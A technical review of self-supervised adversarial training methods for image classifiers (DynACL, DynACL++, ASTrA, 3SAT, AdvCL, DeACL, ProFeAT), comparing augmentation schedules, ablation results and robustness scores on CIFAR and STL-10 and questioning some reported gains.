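| 500–549 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 77.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 950–999 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

The last 50 epochs of Luo and colleagues' schedule use s = 0.05. They describe the schedule as ending at s = 0, but their formula would reach 0 only at epoch 1,000, and training ends at epoch 999. This makes little practical difference because at s = 0.05 the encoder receives almost the whole image, and about 90% of positive pairs have no colour change in either view.

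DynACL's augmentation strength averages 0.525 over the run, nearly the same as the fixed s = 0.5 at which ACL scored 41.79% under AutoAttack. So milder augmentation on average doesn't explain DynACL's higher score.

The encoder is meant to learn to group images first, while strong augmentation makes views of different images overlap, and then to resist attacks on images that resemble the test set. It could forget the grouping in the second stage. On the number line used earlier, training might begin with shifts of r = 1, which force images 0 and 1 of class A to share a vector. If r then falls to 0.3, the two images have no views in common, so nothing pulls their vectors together and the contrastive loss still pushes them apart. DynACL's encoders lose some standard accuracy but keep most of the grouping. One possible reason is that the learning rate also falls during training, following a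 cosine curve to about 15% of its starting value by epoch 750.

DynACL also uses two techniques from BYOL, the label-free method that BYORL adapts. A stop-gradient treats the vector for one view in a pair as a fixed target, so training updates the weights only through the other view. A momentum encoder makes that target steadier by computing it with a slowly updated average of the network's recent weights.

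### DynACL++

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to distinguish individual images rather than the classes a classifier needs to separate. DynACL++ adds a short training stage to reduce this mismatch, still without true labels.

It first runs the training images through the momentum encoder with the clean normalization layers, which give more accurate representations than the adversarial ones. K-means then sorts the representations into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating. The cluster numbers serve as stand-in labels.

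The next step freezes the encoder, now with its adversarial layers, and trains a linear classifier on its features for 10 epochs to predict the clusters. TRADES then trains the encoder and classifier together for 25 epochs on the same cluster labels. Without the classifier-only step, an untrained classifier would cause large, nearly random updates to the encoder, which could spoil its features.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 with a linear head trained on clean images. AA is accuracy under AutoAttack, and SA is standard accuracy.

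| Method | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 SA | CIFAR-100 AA | CIFAR-100 SA | STL-10 AA | STL-10 SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 84.35 | 23.27 | 58.98 | 29.21 | 49.38 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 79.32 | 15.68 | 45.34 | 33.24 | 71.21 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 77.41 | 19.25 | 45.73 | 46.59 | 69.67 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 79.81 | 20.05 | 52.26 | 47.21 | 70.93 |

The CIFAR-10 result is better described as a tie between DynACL++ and supervised adversarial training. Luo and colleagues present it as the first time that label-free adversarial training outperformed its supervised counterpart, but the lead is only 0.23 points, less than the variation between repeated runs of a related method. DynACL++ is also 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. The supervised baseline is plain adversarial training, whereas DynACL++ finishes with TRADES. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, weight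 averaging and true labels reached 51.45% in the DAJAT experiments.

On CIFAR-100, DynACL++ closes a little over half of the gap between ACL and supervised training but remains 3.2 points behind supervised training. On STL-10, where the many unlabelled images favour label-free methods, it is 18 points ahead. AdvCL had already reached 45.26% on STL-10 without an annealing schedule, so a high score there doesn't require one.

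The benefit shrinks when the whole network is retrained with labels. After full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, DynACL scored 50.54% and DynACL++ 50.31%, compared with 49.46% for ACL. The clusters add little once training uses true labels, and they can even lower the score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, fully fine-tuned both versions on STL-10 and measured 45.64% for DynACL and 41.84% for DynACL++.

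DynACL++ is more useful when labels are scarce. Luo and colleagues also tested it in a semi-supervised setting, where they fine-tuned a network on the few labelled images, used it to predict labels for the rest, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, DynACL++ reached 48.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.47% for ACL. With labels for 1%, DynACL++ reached 46.95% and ACL 45.65%.

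### How much comes from the augmentation?

Luo and colleagues added DynACL's components to ACL one after another, without the clustering stage.

| Training | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 79.32 |
| With changing augmentation and loss weights | 44.92 | 75.76 |
| Adding the stop-gradient | 45.02 | 75.00 |
| Adding the momentum encoder (DynACL) | 45.04 | 77.41 |

Nearly all of the extra robustness comes from the change in the second row, which lowers standard accuracy by 3.6 points. The stop-gradient and momentum encoder barely affect robustness, but the momentum encoder recovers 2.4 points of standard accuracy.

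However, the second row changes both the augmentation and the loss weights. Luo and colleagues tested them separately only in runs that also included the clustering stage, so every row below includes that stage.

| Training before the clustering stage | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 43.24 | 77.40 |
| "Constant" augmentation schedule | 40.76 | 70.83 |
| Annealed augmentation, equal loss weights | 44.81 | 77.83 |
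| Annealed augmentation and changing loss weights | 46.46 | 79.81 |

Changing the loss weights adds 1.65 points of robustness. The gain from annealing the augmentation depends on which of the first two rows is the baseline. It is 1.6 points over ACL, about the same as the gain from the loss weights, and 4.1 points over "constant", more than twice as much.

Both rows describe training without annealing, but they differ by 2.5 points. The first is ordinary ACL. The second comes from a comparison of schedules for DynACL++, so it presumably includes the stop-gradient and momentum encoder, but those had little effect on robustness and together raised standard accuracy. A difference in augmentation strength is a more likely explanation, though Luo and colleagues don't specify the strength for the "constant" run. Its standard accuracy of 70.83% suggests weak augmentation, since lowering s reduced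 ACL's standard accuracy in the fixed-strength experiments. Weak augmentation would also give poorer clusters. A constant s = 0.5 fits less well, because ACL at that strength scored 41.79% before any clustering stage, and that stage improved robustness in the other comparisons.

If this is right, the ACL row is the better baseline for comparing annealing with the usual full strength, and the smaller estimate of 1.6 points applies. But that estimate holds only when the clustering stage follows. The clustering stage adds 5.6 points to ACL and only 1.4 to DynACL, so clustering and annealing seem to fix some of the same problem. This would make sense if the clustering stage used mild augmentation, as supervised adversarial training normally does, because the encoder would then finish training on images similar to those in the test set, with or without annealing.

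A run with annealed augmentation, equal loss weights and no clustering stage would measure the augmentation's effect directly, but Luo and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report a run that shifts the loss weights while keeping the augmentation fixed.

The exact reweighting rate is less important. With λ at 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, DynACL++ scored 45.63%, 46.23%, 46.46% and 46.01% under AutoAttack. Surprisingly, standard accuracy was highest, at 80.46%, with λ = 1, which takes the most weight away from the clean loss. A heavier adversarial loss may help on clean images because the final encoder uses the adversarial normalization layers, which only that loss trains directly.

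### Step length, end point and order

DynACL++ isn't sensitive to the length of the steps. Changing the strength every epoch gave 45.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, and steps of 25, 50 and 100 epochs gave 45.99%, 46.46% and 45.79%. Luo and colleagues suggest that very frequent changes may prevent the model from adapting to each level, but single runs that differ by 0.7 points are weak evidence for this. Longer steps may also be more practical because they reduce how often the training program has to reload its data, if it reloads at each change. Luo and colleagues' poster calls the step length, K, the "data reload frequency".

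The final part of the schedule, when images are almost unaugmented, also contributes little. In one run, Luo and colleagues stopped lowering the strength when it reached 0.3 at epoch 700. DynACL++ then scored 45.89% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.46% for the full schedule, and its standard accuracy was slightly higher (80.14% versus 79.81%). Most of the benefit must therefore come from the earlier reductions.

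Luo and colleagues don't report a run with the schedule reversed, from weak to strong, so it is hard to say whether the order of the strengths matters or only their variety. DynACL trains the encoder on 20 different strengths, and mixing mild and strong augmentation can help by itself, as it did in DAJAT. In their 2024 label-free method, Zhang and colleagues also gave mild and strong augmentation separate normalization layers, and they dispute the view that strong augmentation must harm robustness.

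A fair test would use the same 20 levels in reversed or random order and keep the original schedule for the loss weights. If the mixture of levels matters, all three orders should give similar results. If the levels at the end of training matter, the reversed order should do much worse, since it would finish with small, recoloured crops just as the learning rate approaches zero.

Training without adversarial attacks provides some support for ending with weak augmentation. *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy* (Touvron et al., 2019) pointed out that random resized crops make objects look larger in training than at test time. Briefly fine-tuning a few layers at the test resolution improved accuracy on ImageNet. The object detector YOLOX (2021) trains with mixup and with mosaic, which stitches four images into one, but switches both off for the last 15 of its 300 epochs. These examples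 show that a network can keep what it learned from strong augmentation while adjusting to more natural images. But both use labels throughout, so the training task continues to group examples by class after the augmentation becomes weak, which a contrastive loss doesn't do.

### Robust overfitting and training time

Luo and colleagues trained DynACL for up to 2,000 epochs and found that its long final phase of mild augmentation did not cause the robust overfitting seen in supervised adversarial training. In a 1,000-epoch run, the last 250 epochs use s = 0.25 or below, where the smallest crops keep about as much of the image as padded crops do. DynACL kept improving until the end of training, whereas supervised training began to overfit after about 100 epochs and eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy on test images.

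The schedule probably isn't why DynACL's robust accuracy keeps rising during training, because ordinary ACL's also rises throughout a normal run. The contrastive task seems to protect against robust overfitting, and mild augmentation late in training doesn't remove that protection. However, DynACL's training images become more like the test images as training proceeds, which should by itself raise test robustness and could hide a small amount of overfitting.

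Annealing adds almost no training time. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, ACL took 32.7 hours, DynACL 29.4 and DynACL++ 30.3, while AdvCL took 105. DynACL is faster than ACL because the stop-gradient saves part of the computation. Luo and colleagues' code repository lists a similar training time of around one day.

That is still a lot of computation for 50,000 tiny images, and it limits what researchers can test. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (2023) reports ACL results on ImageNet only for selected subsets, because training a large network on the full dataset would have taken too long, even with the photos shrunk to 32×32 pixels.

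Xu and colleagues also tested DynACL with larger networks and larger images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.01% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-34 and 47.19% with a ResNet-50, about 2 points more than with a ResNet-18. With a WideResNet-28-10 it reached only 41.13%, which they attribute to small batches, since their GPU memory limited them to 128 images. On ImageNette, at 256×256 pixels, DynACL scored 57.15% with a ResNet-18 and 58.98% with a ResNet-50. Annealing therefore works on images of ordinary size, but these tests include no ACL run at fixed strength, so they don't measure how much it helps there.

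### Corrupted images and other datasets

Strong augmentation trains an encoder to ignore changes in colour and framing, and an encoder that finishes training on weak augmentation might lose some of that tolerance. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at severities from 1 to 5. They used Luo and colleagues' published weights and a linear head trained on clean images. The figures are accuracy in per cent with no attack.

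| Pretraining | Uncorrupted | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 78.27 | 76.57 | 71.78 | 62.78 |
| DynACL | 75.39 | 73.92 | 69.01 | 62.51 |

DynACL starts 2.9 points behind ACL on uncorrupted images, and corruption never widens that gap. At severity 5, ACL has lost 15.5 points and DynACL 12.9. Annealing lowers accuracy in general, but there is no sign in these figures that it makes the encoder more sensitive to corruption. Xu and colleagues conclude that DynACL does worse on corrupted images, and suggest that weak augmentation late in training makes it overfit to the CIFAR-10 training images. After full adversarial fine-tuning, however, DynACL was slightly ahead of ACL at all three severities.

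The same researchers pretrained encoders on one dataset and trained the linear head on another. Each cell gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then standard accuracy.

| Pretraining data → test data | ACL | DynACL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 9.98 / 32.61 | 11.01 / 27.66 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 25.41 / 56.53 | 28.52 / 52.45 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 18.72 / 60.90 | 25.23 / 59.12 |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 21.77 / 46.19 | 23.17 / 47.54 |

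DynACL was more robust in all four cases, by 1.0 to 6.5 points, so the benefit extends beyond the images on which the encoder finished its training. Its standard accuracy was lower in three of them. The largest drop, 5 points, came from moving from 10 classes to 100, which requires a classifier to make distinctions that the original classes didn't require. Features learned under strong augmentation may transfer better to such a task, at least on unattacked images.

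### Later methods

Some later methods keep DynACL's schedule, while others are designed to make it unnecessary. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack, with a ResNet-18 and a linear head trained on clean images.

| Method | Augmentation schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynACL | Strong to weak | 45.04 | 19.25 | 46.59 |
| DynACL++ | Strong to weak | 46.46 | 20.05 | 47.21 |
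| DynACL-AIR | Strong to weak | 45.17 | 20.45 | 47.66 |
| DynACL-AIR++ | Strong to weak | 46.99 | 20.61 | 47.90 |
| ASTrA | None reported | 46.40 | 21.34 | 47.62 |
| ASTrA++ | None reported | 46.92 | 21.95 | 48.21 |

On CIFAR-10, the best four methods are within 0.6 points of each other and less than 0.8 points above supervised adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, all six methods score below supervised training's 23.27%.

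For DynACL-AIR, Xu and colleagues kept the schedule and loss weights, dropped the stop-gradient and momentum encoder, and added a penalty for inconsistent encoder responses to different augmentations. On CIFAR-10, the method mainly improved standard accuracy, from 75.39% to 78.08%. DynACL-AIR++ adds the clustering stage.

In *ASTrA*, Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) change the attack rather than the augmentation, arguing that a fixed attack can't suit every image at every stage of training. They train a second network, the strategy network, to choose the perturbation budget (3 to 15 on the 0–255 scale), step size (1 to 6) and number of PGD steps (3 to 14) for each image. Its reward is higher when the attack raises the encoder's adversarial contrastive loss, and lower when the encoder's loss on clean views is high. Choosing from a list of settings has no gradient, so they train the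 strategy network with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it leads to a high reward. They also add a third term to the encoder's loss, which matches each clean view with its attacked version.

ASTrA took 23.4 hours on an H100 graphics card with a ResNet-18 as the strategy network, compared with 20.5 hours for ACL. Training ASTrA for 2,000 epochs instead of 1,000, a version called ASTrA++, added about half a point on each dataset. ASTrA's standard accuracy was 80.54% on CIFAR-10, 3 points above DynACL's, and 78.00% on STL-10, more than 8 points above DynACL's.

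ASTrA reached 46.40% with full-strength augmentation and well-chosen attacks. If that result holds, strong augmentation doesn't by itself prevent an encoder from matching plain supervised training, and part of ACL's weakness comes from its fixed attack. But the size of ASTrA's gain depends heavily on which attack budgets are available. When Chhipa and colleagues restricted the strategy network to odd-numbered budgets from 3 to 15, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.40% to 40.18%. With just four budgets (3, 7, 11 and 15), it fell to 38.10%, barely better than ACL. It is hard to see why a budget of 8 should help so much when 7 and 9 are available. Choosing the strength at random for each image gave 38.21%, and a hand-made schedule gave 38.40%. Another group needs to confirm the result before it can count as strong evidence about augmentation.

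ASTrA also looks more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 54.02%, 7.6 points higher than under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues found a difference of only 3.4 points for DynACL.

Chhipa and colleagues also added ASTrA's learned attacks to DynACL. After full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the combination reached 51.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.54% for DynACL alone and 50.84% for ASTrA alone. Most pretraining methods score within a point or two of each other on this test, so the difference is sizeable. It suggests that annealing still helps when the attacks adapt to each image.

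## What if only unaugmented images are attacked?

DynACL weakens the augmentation for its clean and adversarial losses together. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps strong views for the clean loss and attacks only whole, unaugmented images. With a frozen encoder, it reached 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.04% for DynACL. But 3SAT also changes the loss, the batch normalization and the training schedule, so the unaugmented attacks may account for only part of the gain.

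### How 3SAT works

3SAT builds on BYOL, the method that BYORL adapts, which matches two views of an image without pushing other images away. For two inputs u and v, the loss is

$$\ell(u,v) = \left\| \frac{f_m(u)}{\|f_m(u)\|_2} - \frac{h(f(v))}{\|h(f(v))\|_2} \right\|_2^2$$

Here f is the encoder, f_m is the momentum encoder (a slowly averaged copy of f), and h is the predictor (a small extra network). Both vectors have length 1, so the loss is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they are perpendicular.

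For each image x, 3SAT draws two strong views, x̃ and x̃⁺, and also keeps the original. Five steps of PGD then look for the perturbation δ that moves the vector for x + δ as far as possible from the vector for x. The full loss at epoch t is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \ell(\tilde{x}^+, \tilde{x}) + \alpha(t) \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x, x + \delta), \qquad \alpha(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{t - W}{T - W}\right)$$

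The clean loss is ordinary BYOL, which learns to group images by matching strong views. The adversarial loss only penalizes movement of an image's vector under attack. T is the total number of epochs, 1,000, and W is the length of a warm-up period with no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, W is 0, so the adversarial weight α rises linearly from 0 to almost 1 during training. On CIFAR-100, W is 200, so α reaches one half at epoch 600.

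This design also saves time because 3SAT attacks one view per image, while ACL and DynACL attack two. With k PGD steps, Fang and colleagues count 4 + 2k passes through the network for 3SAT and 4 + 4k for DynACL, which is 14 and 24 passes with five steps. Pretraining with 3SAT took 14.3 hours on an RTX 3090, about half as long as with DynACL on the same type of card.

### Why training collapses without the schedule

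When Fang and colleagues gave the adversarial loss its full weight from the first epoch, training collapsed. A perturbation of 8/255 barely changes a picture, so the vectors for an image and its attacked copy start out much closer together than those for two strongly augmented views. The encoder can bring them even closer by becoming less sensitive to its input. In the extreme case, it gives every image the same vector, and attacks cannot change it.

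That trivial solution also makes the BYOL loss zero. A contrastive loss would penalise it heavily, because identical vectors can't distinguish one image from another. Ordinary BYOL training usually avoids the trivial solution anyway, but this is harder when an adversarial loss favours it from the first epoch.

Fang and colleagues describe a second problem. If the encoder learns to ignore perturbations while its features are still poor, the adversarial loss is already low, so it does little to make later, better features robust. Raising the weight gradually lets the encoder learn useful features first.

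The collapse was only partial. The failed encoder appears on a plot whose axes begin at 40% standard accuracy and 20% robust accuracy, whereas an encoder that gave every image the same vector would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

### Results with a frozen encoder

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 with a linear head trained on clean images. AA is accuracy under AutoAttack, and SA is standard accuracy. The last row gives BYOL's accuracy without adversarial training, as reported in *A Generalized Learning Framework for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025).

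| Method | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 SA | CIFAR-100 AA | CIFAR-100 SA | STL-10 AA | STL-10 SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 46.23 | 84.35 | 23.27 | 58.98 | 29.21 | 49.38 |
| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 | 78.08 | 20.45 | 46.84 | 47.66 | 72.30 |
| 3SAT | 49.73 | 89.14 | 28.04 | 57.89 | 48.20 | 83.97 |
| BYOL | – | 91.73 | – | 66.60 | – | 91.99 |

3SAT beats DynACL-AIR in robust accuracy by 4.56 points on CIFAR-10, 7.59 on CIFAR-100 and 0.54 on STL-10. Fang and colleagues did not include the versions of DynACL that add a clustering stage. 3SAT beats the best of those, DynACL-AIR++, by 2.7, 7.4 and 0.3 points.

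The CIFAR-100 result is the most impressive, since DynACL and its variants all scored below supervised adversarial training there. 3SAT's 28.04% is also competitive with stronger supervised methods, even though its encoder was trained without labels and its linear head was trained without adversarial examples. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the four best 18-layer networks for CIFAR-100 score between 27.14% and 28.88%.

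3SAT's standard accuracy is 2.6 points below BYOL's on CIFAR-10 and 8 to 9 points below on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Fang and colleagues write that 3SAT loses almost none of the quality of ordinary self-supervised representations, which is fair only for CIFAR-10.

### The fine-tuned score

The abstract of *3SAT* reports a much larger improvement of 16.19 points on CIFAR-10, which comes from full adversarial fine-tuning. These are the AutoAttack results for all three test procedures.

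| Procedure | DynACL-AIR | 3SAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, clean images | 45.17 | 49.73 | 4.56 |
| Linear head, adversarial examples | 46.01 | 54.81 | 8.80 |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 50.60 | 66.79 | 16.19 |

Strangely, full fine-tuning more than triples the difference here, when it normally makes pretraining methods perform more alike. Standard accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.55%, higher than the 92.82% that Kim and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 trained with labels and no defence. Adversarial training usually lowers standard accuracy by several points.

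The score also looks unusual compared with the four best CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026. All four networks trained on millions of synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10.

| Network | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT, ResNet-18 | 66.79 | 93.55 | None |
| Best ResNet-18 | 55.54 | 84.59 | 10 million |
| Best PreActResNet-18 | 58.63 | 87.35 | 100 million |
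| Best WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73 | 92.16 | 20 million |
| Top entry, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 93.68 | 300 million |

Fang and colleagues compare their result with the ResNet-18 entry, which gives a margin of 11.25 points. The margin is 8.2 points over the PreActResNet-18, a close variant with its layers in a different order. Without extra images, the best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard is a DAJAT network at 52.48%, more than 14 points behind 3SAT. If 3SAT's 66.79% is right, a small network trained on 50,000 images nearly matches the best WideResNet-28-10, which has more than three times as many parameters.

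RobustBench has no entry for 3SAT, so it provides no re-evaluation. A second test would be worthwhile because even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One network on the leaderboard scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% once the evaluators added attacks made against a different network. Fang and colleagues have published their code, so other groups can run such tests.

It would also help to know how well their fine-tuning procedure works from other starting points. Their figures for ACL, AdvCL and DynACL are identical to those of Luo and colleagues, so they appear to have copied them instead of fine-tuning those encoders themselves. (They list RoCL at 8.72% with an adversarially trained linear head, but Luo and colleagues report 29.69%. The lower number is RoCL's CIFAR-100 score from another table.) They also don't report fine-tuning from random weights or from plain BYOL. If either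 came close to 66.79%, that score would be due mostly to the fine-tuning or the testing, not to 3SAT's pretraining.

The results with fewer labels give some reason to suspect the supervised stage. 3SAT's score rose 14.5 points, from 52.25% with labels for 1% of the images to 60.64% with labels for 10% and 66.79% with all of them. DynACL++ gained only 3.4 points over the same range. Until someone runs these checks, the frozen-encoder scores are better evidence about augmentation.

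### Attacking augmented images instead

Fang and colleagues also tried attacking augmented images within 3SAT. The adversarial loss stayed high and standard accuracy was much lower, so they concluded that attacking the original images was the right choice.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. As written, the loss for the augmented version matches an attacked view with the other view of the same image, which may be a quite different crop, while the loss for the original version matches an image with its own attacked copy. Training may have failed because the first match was too hard, so the result doesn't show that attacking augmented images is harmful. A fairer comparison would match an augmented view with its own attacked copy, ℓ(x̃, x̃ + δ), which is about as easy as the original task.

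BYOL-style methods can work even when augmented views are attacked. BYORL became fairly robust with such attacks, although it needed a larger network and forty PGD steps.

The warm-up experiment is easier to interpret because only the schedule changes. Fang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100, with 1,000 epochs in total.

| Warm-up epochs | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.96 | 51.06 |
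| 200 | 28.04 | 57.89 |
| 400 | 29.01 | 57.87 |
| 600 | 28.86 | 59.08 |
| 800 | 27.14 | 60.68 |

A warm-up of 200 epochs without attacks added 3.1 points of robustness and 6.8 points of standard accuracy. Longer warm-ups made little further difference to robustness. Even after 800 epochs of plain BYOL, the remaining 200 epochs with attacks were enough to reach 27.14% robust accuracy. So on this dataset the encoder can learn almost all of its features without attacks and become robust late in training. This resembles training a clean model first and using it to guide a robust one.

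Raising the weight gradually seems to matter more than the warm-up. With no warm-up, but with the weight still rising from zero, 3SAT outperformed DynACL-AIR on CIFAR-100 by 4.5 points.

### One set of normalization layers

ACL and DynACL use separate batch-normalization layers for clean and attacked images, while 3SAT uses one set for both. Fang and colleagues tested 3SAT with two sets of these layers on CIFAR-10, using a linear head trained on clean images.

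| Layers | AutoAttack | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets, tested with the clean layers | 15.61 | 85.68 |
| Two sets, tested with the adversarial layers | 38.42 | 72.37 |
| One set | 49.73 | 89.14 |

With two sets, 3SAT is less than a point more robust than ACL (37.62%) and much less robust than DynACL. This version also attacks unaugmented images, so those attacks alone don't explain 3SAT's results. Using a single set adds 11.3 points, more than twice 3SAT's lead over DynACL.

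Fang and colleagues argue that separate layers weaken the representation. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, in which merging the two sets of layers lowered ACL's robust accuracy by almost 13 points. The difference may come from the adversarial losses. ACL's adversarial layers process attacked pairs of strong views, and matching those pairs helps the encoder group images. 3SAT's adversarial loss only keeps an image's vector from changing when the image is attacked. If the adversarial layers never process the strong views, they are trained on a task that a constant vector would satisfy, and the clean loss helps them only through the shared weights. With a single set, the same layers are trained on both losses.

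This is only a conjecture, but it fits the low standard accuracy in the second row. It would also mean that unaugmented attacks and shared normalization depend on each other, so dividing the gain between them would make little sense.

The choice of BYOL probably matters less for the quality of the clean features. *A Generalized Learning Framework for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports nearly the same linear accuracy for BYOL and SimCLR on CIFAR-10 (91.73% and 91.80%) and CIFAR-100 (66.60% and 66.83%). BYOL could still help robustness because it doesn't push the features of different images apart. In the DeACL experiments, adding a term that pushes them apart lowered robust accuracy by 11 points.

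### AdvCL as a test case

AdvCL attacked unaugmented images four years before 3SAT, but Luo and colleagues measured only 37.46% for AdvCL on CIFAR-10, slightly less than for ACL. Taken alone, this result suggests that attacking unaugmented images doesn't help.

In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan and colleagues gave the same reason for their design as Fang and colleagues did later. Attackers target whole images, so perturbing aggressive crops may be poor preparation. The AdvCL loss is

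$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_{\text{CL}}(\tilde{x}_1, \tilde{x}_2, x + \delta, x_h) \; + \; \mu \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(c(f(x + \delta')), \hat{y}\big)$$

The first term is a contrastive loss on four versions of each image, which are two strongly augmented views, the attacked original, and x_h, which keeps only fine detail such as edges. The loss pulls these four together and pushes them away from other images. The second term, weighted by μ, is adversarial training with a classifier c that uses cluster numbers ŷ as stand-in labels. The clusters come from a separate model trained on ImageNet.

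Fan and colleagues varied the contrastive part on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear head on clean images, then measured accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and standard accuracy.

| Versions of each image | PGD | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked view, one clean view | 42.12 | 77.07 |
| Two attacked views | 42.48 | 73.12 |
| Two attacked views, two clean views | 43.51 | 74.22 |
| Attacked original, two clean views | 50.19 | 80.17 |
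| The same, plus fine detail | 50.45 | 80.85 |

Attacking the original image raised robust accuracy by about 7 points and standard accuracy by at least 3. No two rows differ only in which image is attacked. But the first three rows are within 1.4 points of each other, so the number of views is unlikely to explain the increase.

The gain may be smaller under AutoAttack, which Fan and colleagues did not use for this comparison. In their main results, AdvCL was 7.6 points ahead of ACL under PGD but only 3.4 points ahead under AutoAttack (42.57% versus 39.13%).

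The 37.46% comes from a version of AdvCL in which Luo and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained on the same images as AdvCL, to keep the comparison free of extra data. But when Fan and colleagues made the clusters with a SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL still reached 50.10% under PGD and 80.34% standard accuracy, about the same as with ImageNet. Without clusters, it reached 48.89% and 77.73%. Luo and colleagues' version had a standard accuracy of only 73.23%, so some other setting probably differed too. On STL-10, their version was 12 points more robust than ACL.

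AdvCL is therefore not good evidence against attacking only unaugmented images, and its ablation is some of the best evidence for doing so. But AdvCL gains less from these attacks than 3SAT does. It attacks a whole image, which narrows the distribution gap, but the encoder must still match that image with two strongly augmented views. 3SAT compares its attacked image only with the clean original. AdvCL also pushes different images apart, uses three sets of normalization layers, and has no schedule that raises the adversarial loss from zero. Any of these differences could be limiting its gains. Normalization is a natural one to test first, because 3SAT lost 11 points with separate layers.

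## Can a separately trained clean model make strong augmentation useful?

A clean model can learn from strongly augmented images without any attacks and then guide the training of a second, robust model. DeACL does this, using strong augmentation only in the clean stage. The later methods ProFeAT and DAQ-SDP also train the robust model on strongly augmented images, and they improve results most in larger networks. However, their strong augmentations differ from the set used in contrastive learning. A 2026 method also beat both on small networks using only mild augmentation in the robust stage.

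### Two stages instead of one

DeACL's teacher, f_T, is an ordinary SimCLR encoder that Zhang and colleagues train for 1,000 epochs with the usual strong augmentation and then freeze. The student, f_S, sees only padded crops and flips, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f_S(x), f_T(x)\big) - \lambda \cos\big(f_S(x+\delta), f_S(x)\big)$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, x is the mildly augmented image, and λ is 2. The first term lowers the loss when the student's vector matches the teacher's, and the second lowers it when the student's vector stays steady under attack. If the student did both perfectly, the loss would be −3. Five steps of PGD search for the perturbation δ that moves the student's vector furthest from the teacher's.

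This is close to the TRADES loss, with the teacher's vector in place of a label. The teacher has almost no robustness, so the student has to get its robustness from the second term. Matching the attacked image directly to the teacher's vector worked less well.

Training in two stages lets each stage use its own settings. The second stage works best with the settings of supervised adversarial training, which include mild augmentation, a large weight decay and no projection head. Adding a projection head lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 42.48%. The student also doesn't need a loss term that pushes the vectors of different images apart, because the teacher's vectors for them already differ.

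Starting the student from the teacher's weights, which is the default, makes little difference. A student that started from random weights still reached 44.63% robust accuracy, so the clean stage must help mostly through the target vectors. The choice of teacher matters more, since across five label-free methods for training it, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 41.31% (Barlow Twins) to 46.29% (MoCo v2), while its standard accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%.

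DeACL also takes less compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that contrastive learning needs perhaps 10 times as many epochs as supervised training, and that attacks make each epoch perhaps 7 times slower. Doing both at once multiplies training time by 70, whereas doing one after the other multiplies it by about 17. They measured 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL on CIFAR-10, against 2.65 for ACL and 12.6 for AdvCL. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies the same second stage to already trained encoders, partly because this takes much less compute than adversarial training from scratch.

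With a ResNet-18 and a linear head trained on clean images, DeACL scored slightly higher than DynACL under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It reached 20.34% on CIFAR-100 and used no annealing schedule.

### Strong views for the student

DeACL improves little when the network gets larger. ProFeAT, which Addepalli and colleagues developed to fix this, changes both the loss and the augmentation.

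The change to the loss lets the student copy the teacher less closely. SimCLR trains the teacher to distinguish individual images rather than classes, so a student that copies every detail may suppress features that would help with classification. Addepalli and colleagues therefore attach the teacher's frozen projection head to both networks and average two DeACL-style losses, one on the representations and one on the projection head's outputs. The student's representation can then differ from the teacher's in ways that don't affect those outputs.

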